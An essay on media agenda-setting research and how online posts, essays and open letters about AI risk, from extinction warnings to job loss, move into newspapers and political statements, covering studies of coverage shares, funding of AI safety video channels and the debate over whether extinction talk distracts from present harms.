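# How online content sets the mainstream news agenda on AI risk

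## Agenda-setting and the two questions about AI risk

Agenda-setting is the process by which attention to an issue passes from newspapers to their readers, from one news outlet to another, or from the news to a legislature. Communication researchers have studied it since 1968, mostly in relation to elections, crime and the environment. AI risk here means possible serious harm from AI, ranging from discrimination by present systems to human extinction. Agenda-setting is relevant to AI risk because many warnings about AI start on the internet, as posts on X (formerly Twitter), essays or open letters, and some later appear in newspapers and politicians' speeches.

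One such sequence took ten days. On Tuesday, February 10, 2026, Matt Shumer, co-founder of the AI company OthersideAI, posted a long essay on X titled "Something Big Is Happening." The San Francisco news site SFist (2026) reported that Shumer likened the moment to February 2020, when only a few people were worried about COVID-19, and argued that two AI models released the week before would soon put people out of work. On Wednesday morning the business magazine Fortune published the essay as a commentary under the title *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). On Friday, February 20, Senator Bernie Sanders told an audience at Stanford University that Congress and the public were "very unprepared for the tsunami that is coming."

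The post plainly led to the Fortune piece, since the magazine ran Shumer's own text. Its influence on Bernie Sanders is less clear. According to *Slow this thing down*, on the website of his Senate office, Sanders spoke after a series of meetings with industry leaders in California, who could have alarmed him even if he had never seen Shumer's post. A commentary in TribLive noted that the post, by then seen more than 80 million times, had arrived amid heavy selling of finance and software shares, when many people were trying the new AI tools. These conditions may have made both Shumer's readers and Sanders more receptive to what they were hearing about AI.

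Because the post came first, the speech can't have caused it, but the order of events rules out little else. A speech or interview in which the politician mentions the post, or repeats something found only in the post, would be better evidence. A comparison with similar weeks in which nobody posted anything of the kind, or in which somebody did and few people noticed, would be better still.

A trace can also upset the obvious reading of the dates. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors put online "AI 2027," a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, published on May 15 as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and six days later released an interview with Vice President JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Paper, podcast, vice president: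 the chain looks complete. But Vance told Douthat, in a passage that the newsletter Faster, Please! reproduced, that he had read the paper and had not listened to the podcast. On his account the online document reached him without the news story in the middle. (He did know about the podcast, so he may have heard of the paper through it.)

### The Chapel Hill study

Agenda-setting research has faced the problem of telling influence from coincidence since it began. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, founded the field. It proposed that readers learn from the news both the facts about an issue and how much importance to attach to it, which they judge by how much space a story gets and where it appears. An agenda here is a ranking of subjects by salience, or prominence. The term does not imply a hidden purpose, and a newspaper's agenda results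 from many small daily decisions by its staff.

McCombs and Shaw tested the idea in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters who had not yet settled on a candidate, whom they expected to be the most open to campaign coverage, and asked which issues concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over nearly the same weeks, they analyzed the political content of the newspapers, news magazines and television news that served the town. The five main issues were foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. The correlation between the emphasis the media gave these issues in their major items and the importance voters gave them was +0.967, where +1 would be a perfect match.

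The correlation is startling but fragile, because it rests on five issues in one university town. A more serious problem is that it fits at least three explanations. Coverage may have shaped the voters' concerns. Editors may have known what their readers already worried about and covered it. Or the war in Vietnam, the unrest in American cities and the candidates' own speeches may have set the priorities of both editors and voters. Because the interviews and the coverage came from the same few weeks, McCombs and Shaw could not tell whether the coverage or the voters' concerns changed first. They acknowledged that their correlations did not prove an agenda-setting effect.

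McCombs reported that most later comparisons of news and public agendas found correlations of +0.50 or better, well below Chapel Hill's but still substantial. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, judged the evidence from scores of studies mixed but favorable on the whole, and often supportive of a causal reading. In one case they describe, the share of Texans naming crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994. Salma Ghanem found that this concern followed the pattern of crime coverage in Texas newspapers, with a correlation of +0.70 over two and a half years. Crime was falling at the time, so a rise in crime cannot have driven both the coverage and the concern.

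Weaver and colleagues also report that the effect is strongest for "unobtrusive" issues, those with which most people have no direct experience. Foreign policy is the usual example. Extinction risk, the narrower claim that advanced AI could kill all or most people, is an extreme case, because nobody has experienced it and people get almost all their beliefs about it from others. People notice the loss of their own job, or a higher electricity bill from a new data center, without news coverage. If the theory carries over to AI, coverage should therefore affect public concern about extinction more than public concern about work, though this is an inference from research on other subjects.

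Legislators can respond to a post, or to a reporter's question about it, long before the subject nears the top of the public's concerns. This departs from the textbook sequence, in which an issue moves from the media agenda to the public agenda and then to the policy agenda. In September 2026, the political newsletter writer Kyle Tharp cited survey data in which AI ranked 29th among American voters' concerns, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year. That same week, dozens of members of Congress issued statements about AI within 48 hours of an Anthropic researcher's resignation post on X, according to Tharp's *Washington wakes to the politics of doom* (2026).

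### How media influence one another

The Chapel Hill study was about the transfer of salience from the news to the public. A different branch of the research, intermedia agenda-setting, covers the transfer of salience from one medium to another, such as from an online post to a newspaper. The course text *Agenda Setting Theory* gives the example of a small Massachusetts paper that sees a New York Times report that American troops are leaving Syria, decides the subject matters, and looks for local families with someone coming home.

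*The Stability of Cable and Broadcast News Intermedia Agenda Setting* (Budak, Stroud and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels at which one medium can influence another's agenda. At the first level, one medium affects which subjects another covers. For example, newspapers might run more stories about AI risk after a surge of posts about it. The second level concerns attributes, the aspects of a subject that coverage stresses. A story about AI risk may focus on extinction, unemployment or biased hiring software. At the third level, one medium passes on a network of links among subjects and attributes, so that the other's coverage of AI regularly mentions electricity prices or rivalry with China, for example.

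The levels affect one another. In Ghanem's Texas data, stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person tracked public concern more closely (+0.78) than crime coverage as a whole. Tone can even counteract the volume of coverage. During the German election of 1990, the tabloid Bild increased its coverage of problems in the former East Germany, yet exposure to the paper was associated with less concern about them later, apparently because most of its early stories were so optimistic. A count of articles mentioning AI would not capture tone, because a month of cheerful stories about new chatbots could give the same total as a month of stories about losing control of AI.

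Another reason to look beyond the number of stories is that, as Budak and colleagues note, outside events largely determine whether and how much a subject gets covered, but have less effect on which aspects a newsroom picks out. When a company releases a powerful model, X and the newspapers will both be full of AI that week, even if neither influenced the other. If the newspapers also adopt an unusual comparison or a particular estimate that first appeared in a post, coincidence is a much weaker explanation.

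Research on intermedia influence had good reason to begin with elite newspapers. In *The Contingency of Intermedia Agenda Setting*, Vliegenthart and Walgrave (2008) list three motives for copying. Journalists have little contact with their audience, so they judge an issue's priority from other media; seeing a rival run the same story confirms that it was news; and no outlet wants to lose readers by missing what a competitor has. All three motives favor the paper that other journalists read first, which in the United States was the New York Times. Timing also favored newspapers, since television producers had the morning papers when they planned the evening bulletin. Five of nine earlier studies in Vliegenthart and Walgrave's review found that newspapers led television news.

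Their own study followed 25 issues through about 180,000 news items from nine Belgian newspapers and television channels between 1993 and 2000. Newspapers influenced television more than television influenced newspapers, and a one-day delay gave the best predictions for all nine outlets. This casts doubt on some of the older literature, which had allowed delays of up to four weeks. Editors who want to match a competitor do not wait a month, and in that time other events can lead both outlets to cover the same subject. One of the nine earlier studies also went against the usual hierarchy. Rainer Mathes and Barbara Pfetsch found in 1991 that issues had passed from Germany's alternative press into its established newspapers, so fringe outlets could already influence mainstream coverage before the web.

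Social media made that route shorter and far busier. Reporters, the people they quote, the politicians they cover and many strangers now read the same feeds, often within minutes of one another. A researcher at an AI company who once needed a journalist to reach the public can now publish first and wait for journalists to follow up. Tharp describes politicians, political reporters and campaign staff as "Twitter-addicted," which explains how a senator and the reporter who will ask about a post can both see it on the same evening. The political scientist Andrew Chadwick called this arrangement the hybrid media system in his 2013 book of that name. He argued that older and newer media depend on each other, rather than one simply replacing the other or each settling into a separate role. Political news takes shape through exchanges among journalists, politicians, activists and ordinary users,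 any of whom may intervene while a story is still developing.

When a newspaper reporter posts a finding on X an hour before the article appears, the finding is on X first even though the newsroom did the reporting, so timing alone doesn't show which one led. Budak and colleagues cite several studies in which newer and traditional outlets influenced each other, and Mercadal (2021), in *Political Agenda Setting and Mass Media*, treats the question of who drives the agenda online as still open.

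### Origin, amplifier and place of discussion

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating three roles that online content can play. It can originate a story, as Shumer's essay did for Fortune, which would have had nothing to print without the post. It can amplify a story that began elsewhere, when online circulation leads more newsrooms to cover it or to cover it for longer. Or a platform can host discussion of the news without affecting what newsrooms do next.

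When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023, he explained his fears about AI to the New York Times (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The interview could not have originated on X. Posts about it amplified the story if they led other outlets to report it, but were discussion if people wrote them because they had just read it. A chart of that week's posts and articles would rise in both cases, so it could not distinguish amplification from discussion.

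Online posts can give journalists a story, amplify one already reported, or discuss coverage after it appears. Discussion is the easiest to mistake for online influence, because posts and coverage rise together even though the coverage prompted the posts. With amplification, a first report should come before the surge of posts and further coverage after it. Researchers can usually identify a story's origin from the article itself, since journalists tend to say where they found it. A single post can also play several roles. It can give one magazine its story, amplify a worry that several others were already covering, and then become the subject of debate under the resulting headlines.

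### Two questions

Two questions follow for AI risk. One is whether online salience moves legacy media (newspapers, news agencies, broadcasters and magazines with professional newsrooms) and elites (legislators, officials and others with power over policy). People who expect that it does can point to the shared platforms and to the speed of the response in September 2026. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) even credited the resignation post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. Skeptics expect the older hierarchy, or events themselves, to account for most of what looks like online influence. They think a post spreads because the subject was already rising, and that politicians who comment on it will drop the subject as easily as they took it up. The writer Claire Berlinski took a version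 of this position within days, when she introduced Josh of Arc's *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (2026) to readers. The piece argued that the herd was finally moving, but Berlinski saw "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted no effect in Congress. Part of their disagreement is over what counts as an effect. Dozens of statements show a change in what members of Congress are talking about, but Congress may still do nothing differently.

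The other question is whether attention to AI risk lasts. Those who expect it to collapse can cite Anthony Downs's well-known issue-attention cycle (1972), in which public alarm fades as people realize what a solution would cost. They can add that news space is scarce and other problems always compete for it. Those who expect attention to persist reply that AI companies keep supplying new events and that some issues stay in the news for years. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) complained that theories of how problems become public issues mainly describe the first, brief burst of coverage and have trouble explaining issues that remain. A third possibility is that a surge dies away within a month but leaves a higher baseline, the level to which attention returns between surges. Nobody can distinguish that outcome from a collapse by looking only at the week of the surge.

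## Who produces online warnings about AI, and whether they distract from present harms

People who warn about AI online include researchers who have just quit AI laboratories and the chief executives of those laboratories. Campaign groups, unpaid forum writers and video makers also publish warnings, some of them with large grants. These sources differ in what they can offer journalists and what they stand to gain, and critics suspect that some of the warnings help the companies being accused.

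Some warnings come from former staff of AI companies, who offer inside knowledge. The most prominent recent example is Jacob Coxon, whose post about resigning from Anthropic went viral in September 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027." A video about it by 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, drew about 8.9 million views by the end of 2025; the charity had hoped for 50,000 at most. Not all former staff warn of extinction. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her, has concentrated on discrimination and other harms of existing systems.

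Company leaders lend status to warnings about AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined leading AI scientists in signing a statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated its words that September (Kayser-Bril, 2026, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published the statement, so it came from campaigners as much as from executives. In March 2023 another campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a pause in the development of more powerful systems.

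Writers on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have a much smaller audience, and many are unpaid. Marcus Abramovitch was unpaid when he compiled *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), which drew 59 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wanted to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, and he started with YouTube because its numbers were the easiest to get. His cost estimates include the value of the video makers' own time, so they are higher than the cash spent.

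| Channel | Estimated cost | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | Grants, including about $2.8 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund |
| Robert Miles | About $1 million over ten years | About $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000 over two years | About $500,000 in revenue, much of it from sponsors |
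| AI Species | $200,000 | Income from the videos |
| AI in Context | $126,000 for one video | 80,000 Hours |

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large foundation that treats advanced AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. Its funding allowed Rational Animations to spend more than all the other channels combined. But spending more did not necessarily mean having more influence. When Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name an AI safety video maker, all of them mentioned Miles first, and three told him they worked in the field because of Miles's videos.

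The figures for reach are less reliable than those for cost. One maker of short clips objected that Abramovitch had undercounted the viewing of his clips tenfold and overcounted his weeks of work. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389 "quality-adjusted" viewer-minutes per dollar, a measure that weights viewing time by the audience and the message. He also noticed that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to its whole channel, and that about 12 million of them came from three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Abramovitch conceded the wide margin of error on the podcast but stood by his cost figures. His measure is based on minutes watched, so a video can score well without being mentioned in any newspaper.

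### Why newsrooms take ready-made stories

Researchers use the term "agenda building" for the efforts of companies, campaigners and other sources to get a subject into the media. Much of this relies on what Oscar Gandy in 1980 called information subsidies, such as press releases, reports and data that a source pays to prepare and a newsroom can use for free. Yan and Kroon (2025), in *Limited corporate influence on social media news*, attribute the appeal of these subsidies to falling revenue, smaller newsrooms and round-the-clock deadlines, which push journalists toward cheap material, including social media posts.

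A resignation post can save a reporter time. A reporter who wants to describe unease inside an AI laboratory would normally have to find employees, win their trust, persuade one to speak on the record and wait for an event that makes the story timely. The post supplies the employee, the quotation, the conflict and the timely event. The reporter still has to confirm that the writer is genuine and ask the company for comment, which may take an afternoon. Finding out whether the warning is true would take far longer, but the story can run without that check because it is accurate to report that a researcher gave the warning.

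If giving journalists easy-to-use material were enough to shape the news agenda, large companies should be very good at it. Yan and Kroon tested whether they are, using 199,273 tweets posted in 2021 by 295 Fortune 500 companies and 16 American news organizations with at least a million followers each. With topic-modeling software, they found 172 topics, including COVID-19 vaccines, Netflix films and banking. They then used a language model to identify which of six "news factors" each topic displayed each month. These are qualities that make journalists consider something newsworthy: surprise, controversy, scope (how many people or places are affected), positive consequences, negative consequences and the involvement of well-known people.

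For each topic, they predicted the day's news tweets from the previous day's news tweets and from company tweets on both days. Leaving aside adjustments for topic and date, their basic model was:

news tweets today = 0.282 + 0.506 × news tweets yesterday + 0.022 × company tweets today − 0.007 × company tweets yesterday

The term for the previous day's company tweets matters most for agenda building, because it shows how news coverage changed after companies tweeted. A hundred extra company tweets on a topic were associated with 0.7 fewer news tweets the next day. The same-day term is positive, but it could easily reflect companies and newsrooms reacting to the same event. When Yan and Kroon added the number of news factors to the model, each factor was associated with 0.072 more news tweets a day, and the previous day's company tweets no longer made a statistically significant difference.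 Company tweets also did not have more influence when their topics were newsworthy.

This is good evidence that big companies cannot get a subject into the news by tweeting about it, but it is weaker evidence about AI than the study's size suggests. Yan and Kroon collected only news tweets that named one of the companies, and they did not study articles. Their software also assigned no topic to about half of all the tweets. The next-day figures would not show an influence that worked within a few hours.

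The companies also rarely tweeted about controversial topics (2% of their tweets, compared with 21% of the news organizations' tweets) or topics with negative consequences (4%, compared with 23%). Both factors predicted news attention in the study, as did a topic's scope. A warning that AI could kill everyone is controversial and describes negative consequences of the largest possible scope. If the same preferences hold for AI, editors would have reason to run such a warning whoever it came from, and its success would not by itself be a sign of corporate power.

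### Industry sources and cautious newspapers

Research on AI coverage gives companies a much larger role. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) examined eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* adds that this was nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government, and that 12% of articles referred to Elon Musk. Nielsen also cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was favorable to AI and treated it largely as an economic subject.

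These findings are compatible with Yan and Kroon's. A product launch can be newsworthy enough to get covered even when a company's promotional tweets are ignored, and the company is then the obvious source for a reporter who needs an explanation. Companies may therefore have less influence over whether a topic makes the news than over what the coverage contains.

Even then, the reporter may not take the company's word. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analyzed 208 articles on AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company. Yet benefits outweighed costs in only 46%, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. More than half mentioned the technology's shortcomings. Grand promises were rare, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier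 promises were more common.

Tone varied widely with who was quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product described, compared with 12% of articles that cited nobody with a stake. Some reporters supplied the criticism themselves. In the New York Times, 38% of the articles that relied wholly on interested parties still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal. Former employees appeared in 32 articles and activists in eight. Sources did not necessarily set the tone, since a reporter planning a critical article will look for critics.

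Vicsek and colleagues found extinction mentioned in only a few articles, and mass unemployment in five. Their sample ends months before the release of ChatGPT, and they suspect that catastrophe became more prominent afterwards. The complaint about extinction talk mostly dates from that later period.

### Extinction as advertising, extinction as diversion

Critics say that warnings of extinction advertise AI and that they draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. These two accusations are easy to confuse, but a warning could do either without the other.

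A few weeks after Coxon resigned, the communication scholar Michael Serazio argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that companies hoping for trillion-dollar stock market listings have to sell something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt." Serazio argued that even a sincere warning can help sell the technology, "intentional or not."

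Put that way, the charge could be true even if the warnings are made in good faith, but it needs evidence about customers or investors, and Serazio offered none. Some of his evidence counts against it. He had studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so companies seem to prefer promises of help in their paid advertising. He also described AI as deeply unpopular, and fear might well impress investors while putting off potential users.

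The view that these warnings distract from present harms has more advocates. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged readers of Scientific American in 2023 to look at real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype." The same year, the editors of Nature asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that editorial. A House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a complaint from the global South that rich countries worry about future suffering while misinformation is already doing damage in places such as Kenya.

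Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives the fullest account of a motive for the warnings. He argues that AI companies found a better way to fight regulation than tobacco companies, which had insisted that the evidence of harm was too weak. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Executives then began to talk about the end of civilization, which made those problems look small and made the companies seem like the only ones able to control what they had created. None of the executives who had called for a moratorium stopped work. After repeating the extinction statement, von der Leyen immediately praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed, and months later she pushed to weaken much of the act.

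That sequence is suggestive, but the companies had been lobbying against the act anyway, and governments had economic reasons to listen. The European Union also adopted the act in 2024, including its rules on discrimination and other present harms. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan. He thinks it likelier that executives noticed how well the story worked, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) similarly said that tales of runaway machines are easy to talk about because they are vivid, but that this does not make them the greatest risk.

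People who defend the warnings reply that many of those who give them have made sacrifices to do so. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, believing he would lose his equity. (OpenAI later said it would not take it.) Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton both gave up their jobs. The campaigners behind the 2023 letter wanted a halt to the companies' most important work, which people acting on the companies' behalf would be unlikely to request. This is a strong answer to the suspicion that everyone who talks about extinction is helping to sell AI. It is a weaker defense of the executives, who signed a warning and continued their work, and it doesn't settle what effect the warnings have.

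The campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that communication about extinction has not produced sustained public mobilization. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. If the idea of extinction were crowding out people's other concerns, one would expect it to be better at recruiting supporters.

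### How much of the news is about extinction

If extinction had taken over AI news, it should account for a large share of the coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured this share in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, using English-language articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories. Their "existential" category includes human extinction, loss of control over AI systems, and systems that act against human interests, so it is somewhat broader than extinction risk alone.

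| Category of risk | Share of articles reporting a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abusive material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could count in several categories, so the shares overlap. Among articles that reported harm, existential risk appeared in 6.7% of those from North America and 9.0% of those from Europe, which tied with the Middle East for the highest share. Across all regions, right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1% of these articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. Of all 42,853 articles about AI that Allaham and colleagues had gathered, fewer than 3% mentioned existential risk.

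Allaham and colleagues' numbers are rough. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, so their sample probably lacks many of the newspapers that politicians read. GPT-4o also put about 15% of the 1,060 effects they had labeled by hand into a plainly wrong category. Still, no plausible correction would bring the figure for existential risk close to those for jobs, elections, privacy or bias.

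The same three researchers sorted a similar body of news differently in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). This sample had 12,385 articles from six countries over the same months, and they used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of risks compiled from 56 earlier classifications. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations," which also covers problems such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. That category appeared in 20.0% of American articles, but the share about extinction was several times smaller. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about failures like weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones about mass harm and the loss of human control.

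Both samples rule out that extinction dominated reporting on AI's harms in the years they cover. They end almost two years before Coxon's resignation, so they cannot describe the coverage of late 2026. Averages over 34 months can also hide short periods, such as the weeks after the May 2023 statement, when extinction may have received far more of the coverage. It is harder to say whether extinction displaced other topics, since its 7% of coverage might otherwise have gone to discrimination or might be extra.

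### What extinction headlines do to readers

Warnings about existential risk could also divert readers' attention from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 participants altogether. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the fourth read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in wording would not affect the comparison.

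Afterwards participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The capability rating for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas it should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The rise in the third experiment was not statistically reliable once Hoes and Gilardi had allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

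One result in the second experiment did resemble a distraction effect. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after the same allowance this fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). When the question was repeated in the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

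On LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cited the paper as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. The evidence does lean that way for readers' beliefs just after they see a handful of headlines. But the rating scale did not make participants choose between worries, so someone could give extinction an eight and bias a nine. Months of headlines might also affect readers differently than five headlines do.

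Editors and legislators have limited time and staff, a constraint that survey participants don't face. If a newspaper sends both of its technology reporters to a hearing on superintelligence, neither can spend that week on a faulty welfare algorithm. The story about the algorithm might never be written, even if every reader still cared about it. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines their participants saw, so their experiments don't test the editorial decisions that critics of the press complain about. To study those decisions, researchers would have to follow the same newsrooms through a surge of extinction coverage and count whether they published fewer stories on harms such as discrimination and surveillance than would be expected from the preceding months.

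## How a post, letter or essay becomes a news story

Most warnings about AI posted online never become news. Before one does, a journalist has to notice it, judge it newsworthy, find a reason to publish it that day, verify it and usually ask somebody for comment. The order can vary, and an editor in a hurry may skip a step, but each step filters out a lot of content.

### From the feed to the newsroom

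More posts probably fail to become news stories because journalists don't notice them than for any other reason. In mid-January 2026 the investment research firm Unicus published a forecast in which companies adopt AI as fast as they can and millions of people live through a recession that official figures don't show. Five weeks later Citrini Research, whose founder James Van Geelen is the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack, posted a scenario with a similar plot. Fortune covered it the next morning. Unicus's founder, Laks Ganapathi, told Lichtenberg (2026) about the resemblance. *The week the AI scare turned real*, Lichtenberg's article about other people's essays, mentions the January forecast only as an aside. Citrini's large readership is the obvious explanation for the difference in coverage, but its scenario was also more vivid because Van Geelen wrote it as a memo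 from June 2028.

Journalists find much of this material in their own feeds. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, told Straight Arrow that reporters come to feel the whole world is discussing a subject because their timeline is, which produces a "swarming effect" (*AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*). So a post that circulates among a few hundred reporters may have a better chance of becoming a news story than one that reaches a much larger audience on a platform reporters rarely open.

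A journalist who notices a post must still judge it newsworthy. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge published the classic account of that judgment in 1965, after studying how Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed twelve factors, including negativity, unexpectedness and the involvement of powerful people. They suggested that an event was more likely to become news if it had more of these factors, and that a high score on one could make up for a low score on another. When Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill revised the list for British media in 2017, they added "shareability." An unknown writer's essay about the dangers of AI is negative but has few of the other factors on the 1965 list, though famous signatories or tens of millions of views can compensate for that.

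Journalists may also judge an item differently if it arrives as a tweet. Shannon McGregor and Logan Molyneux tested this in *Twitter's influence on news judgment* (2020), an online survey experiment with 212 working American journalists. Participants judged how newsworthy headlines were when presented as tweets and as Associated Press wire items. Journalists who used Twitter little in their work judged the tweets less newsworthy. Those who routinely used Twitter for reporting, and those with fewer years of experience, judged the two equally newsworthy.

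An editor has reviewed an AP item but not a tweet, so the heavy Twitter users, who treated the two alike, gave up one check on what they cover. But they did not prefer tweets. McGregor and Molyneux also could not assign journalists to years of heavy or light Twitter use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the subjects they covered. And rating a headline in a survey does not require giving anything up, whereas a reporter who pursues a post gives up another story.

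A story also needs a reason to run today, which journalists call a peg. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that even a day's delay can hurt a story. Galtung and Ruge had made the related point that newspapers favor events that begin and end within a day or so, because that is how often they publish. AI risk fits this schedule badly, because a danger that may take years to arrive is no more newsworthy on one day than the next. Newsrooms can keep putting off an essay about it until everyone has forgotten it. A letter's release, a resignation or a bad day on the stock market can serve as the peg.

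Reporters can verify some facts more easily than others. They can quickly establish that Matt Shumer exists and wrote the essay under his name. Finding out what he may gain from the attention takes longer; according to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), he was investing in companies that make AI infrastructure. Some claims cannot be checked at all in the time available. On November 30, 2026, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), a rumor that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, the encryption behind much of online banking, spread from social media to local television news. Governments issued statements, and people online told each other to fill water jugs. Anthropic published the paper that evening, and RSA had not been broken. Until then, newsrooms could confirm that many people were repeating the rumor, but nobody outside the company could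 compare it with the research.

Requests for comment stop fewer stories than one might expect. Van Geelen did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about the Citrini scenario, and the magazine said so in the article it published. A reply tends to change a story's content, and it can stop publication if it shows that the supposed author did not write the post.

An essay can skip most of this process if a news outlet runs it as an opinion piece. Fortune's first piece on Shumer's essay was the essay itself, so the editors only had to decide that it was worth running, and no reporter had to describe it or test its claims.

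### Open letters

On March 29, 2023, Reuters and the New York Times reported a call for AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before. Both headlines began with "Elon Musk and others." The others, already more than a thousand, included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

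The Future of Life Institute's letter is dated March 22, a week before newspapers covered it, but the date doesn't show that the letter was online for that week. Organizers pass an open letter around privately to gather signatures before they release it, so the public may not have been able to read it on March 22.

The letter was easy for newsrooms to cover because its release was an event, its demand fit in a sentence, and readers knew some of the names on it. But the sign-up process at first let people add names that were not their own. The list briefly included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. Researchers whose work the letter cited also objected to how the organizers had used it. Reuters reported those objections on March 31, giving the letter a second round of coverage.

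The Center for AI Safety's statement, released on May 30, 2023, was only 22 words long, which made it harder to fault and let reporters print it in full. More than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field. Companies rarely warn that their own product might kill everyone, so the statement was also surprising.

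Kevin Roose covered the statement for the New York Times that day. The first version of his article said that industry leaders were "planning to warn" the public and that the Center was expected to release a statement. Roose therefore knew about the statement before it was public, so online enthusiasm cannot have prompted his article. In this respect the statement was also a coordinated launch, with online content released together with a news story arranged in advance.

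Trippenbach and colleagues consider it the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for the most severe risks, but they found that searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low after both letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search figures are a crude guide to what people care about, and they miss discussion on X. Still, if public curiosity online had led newspapers to cover extinction, one would expect more searches for it. The coverage fits better with editors responding to who had signed.

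### The coordinated launch of "AI 2027"

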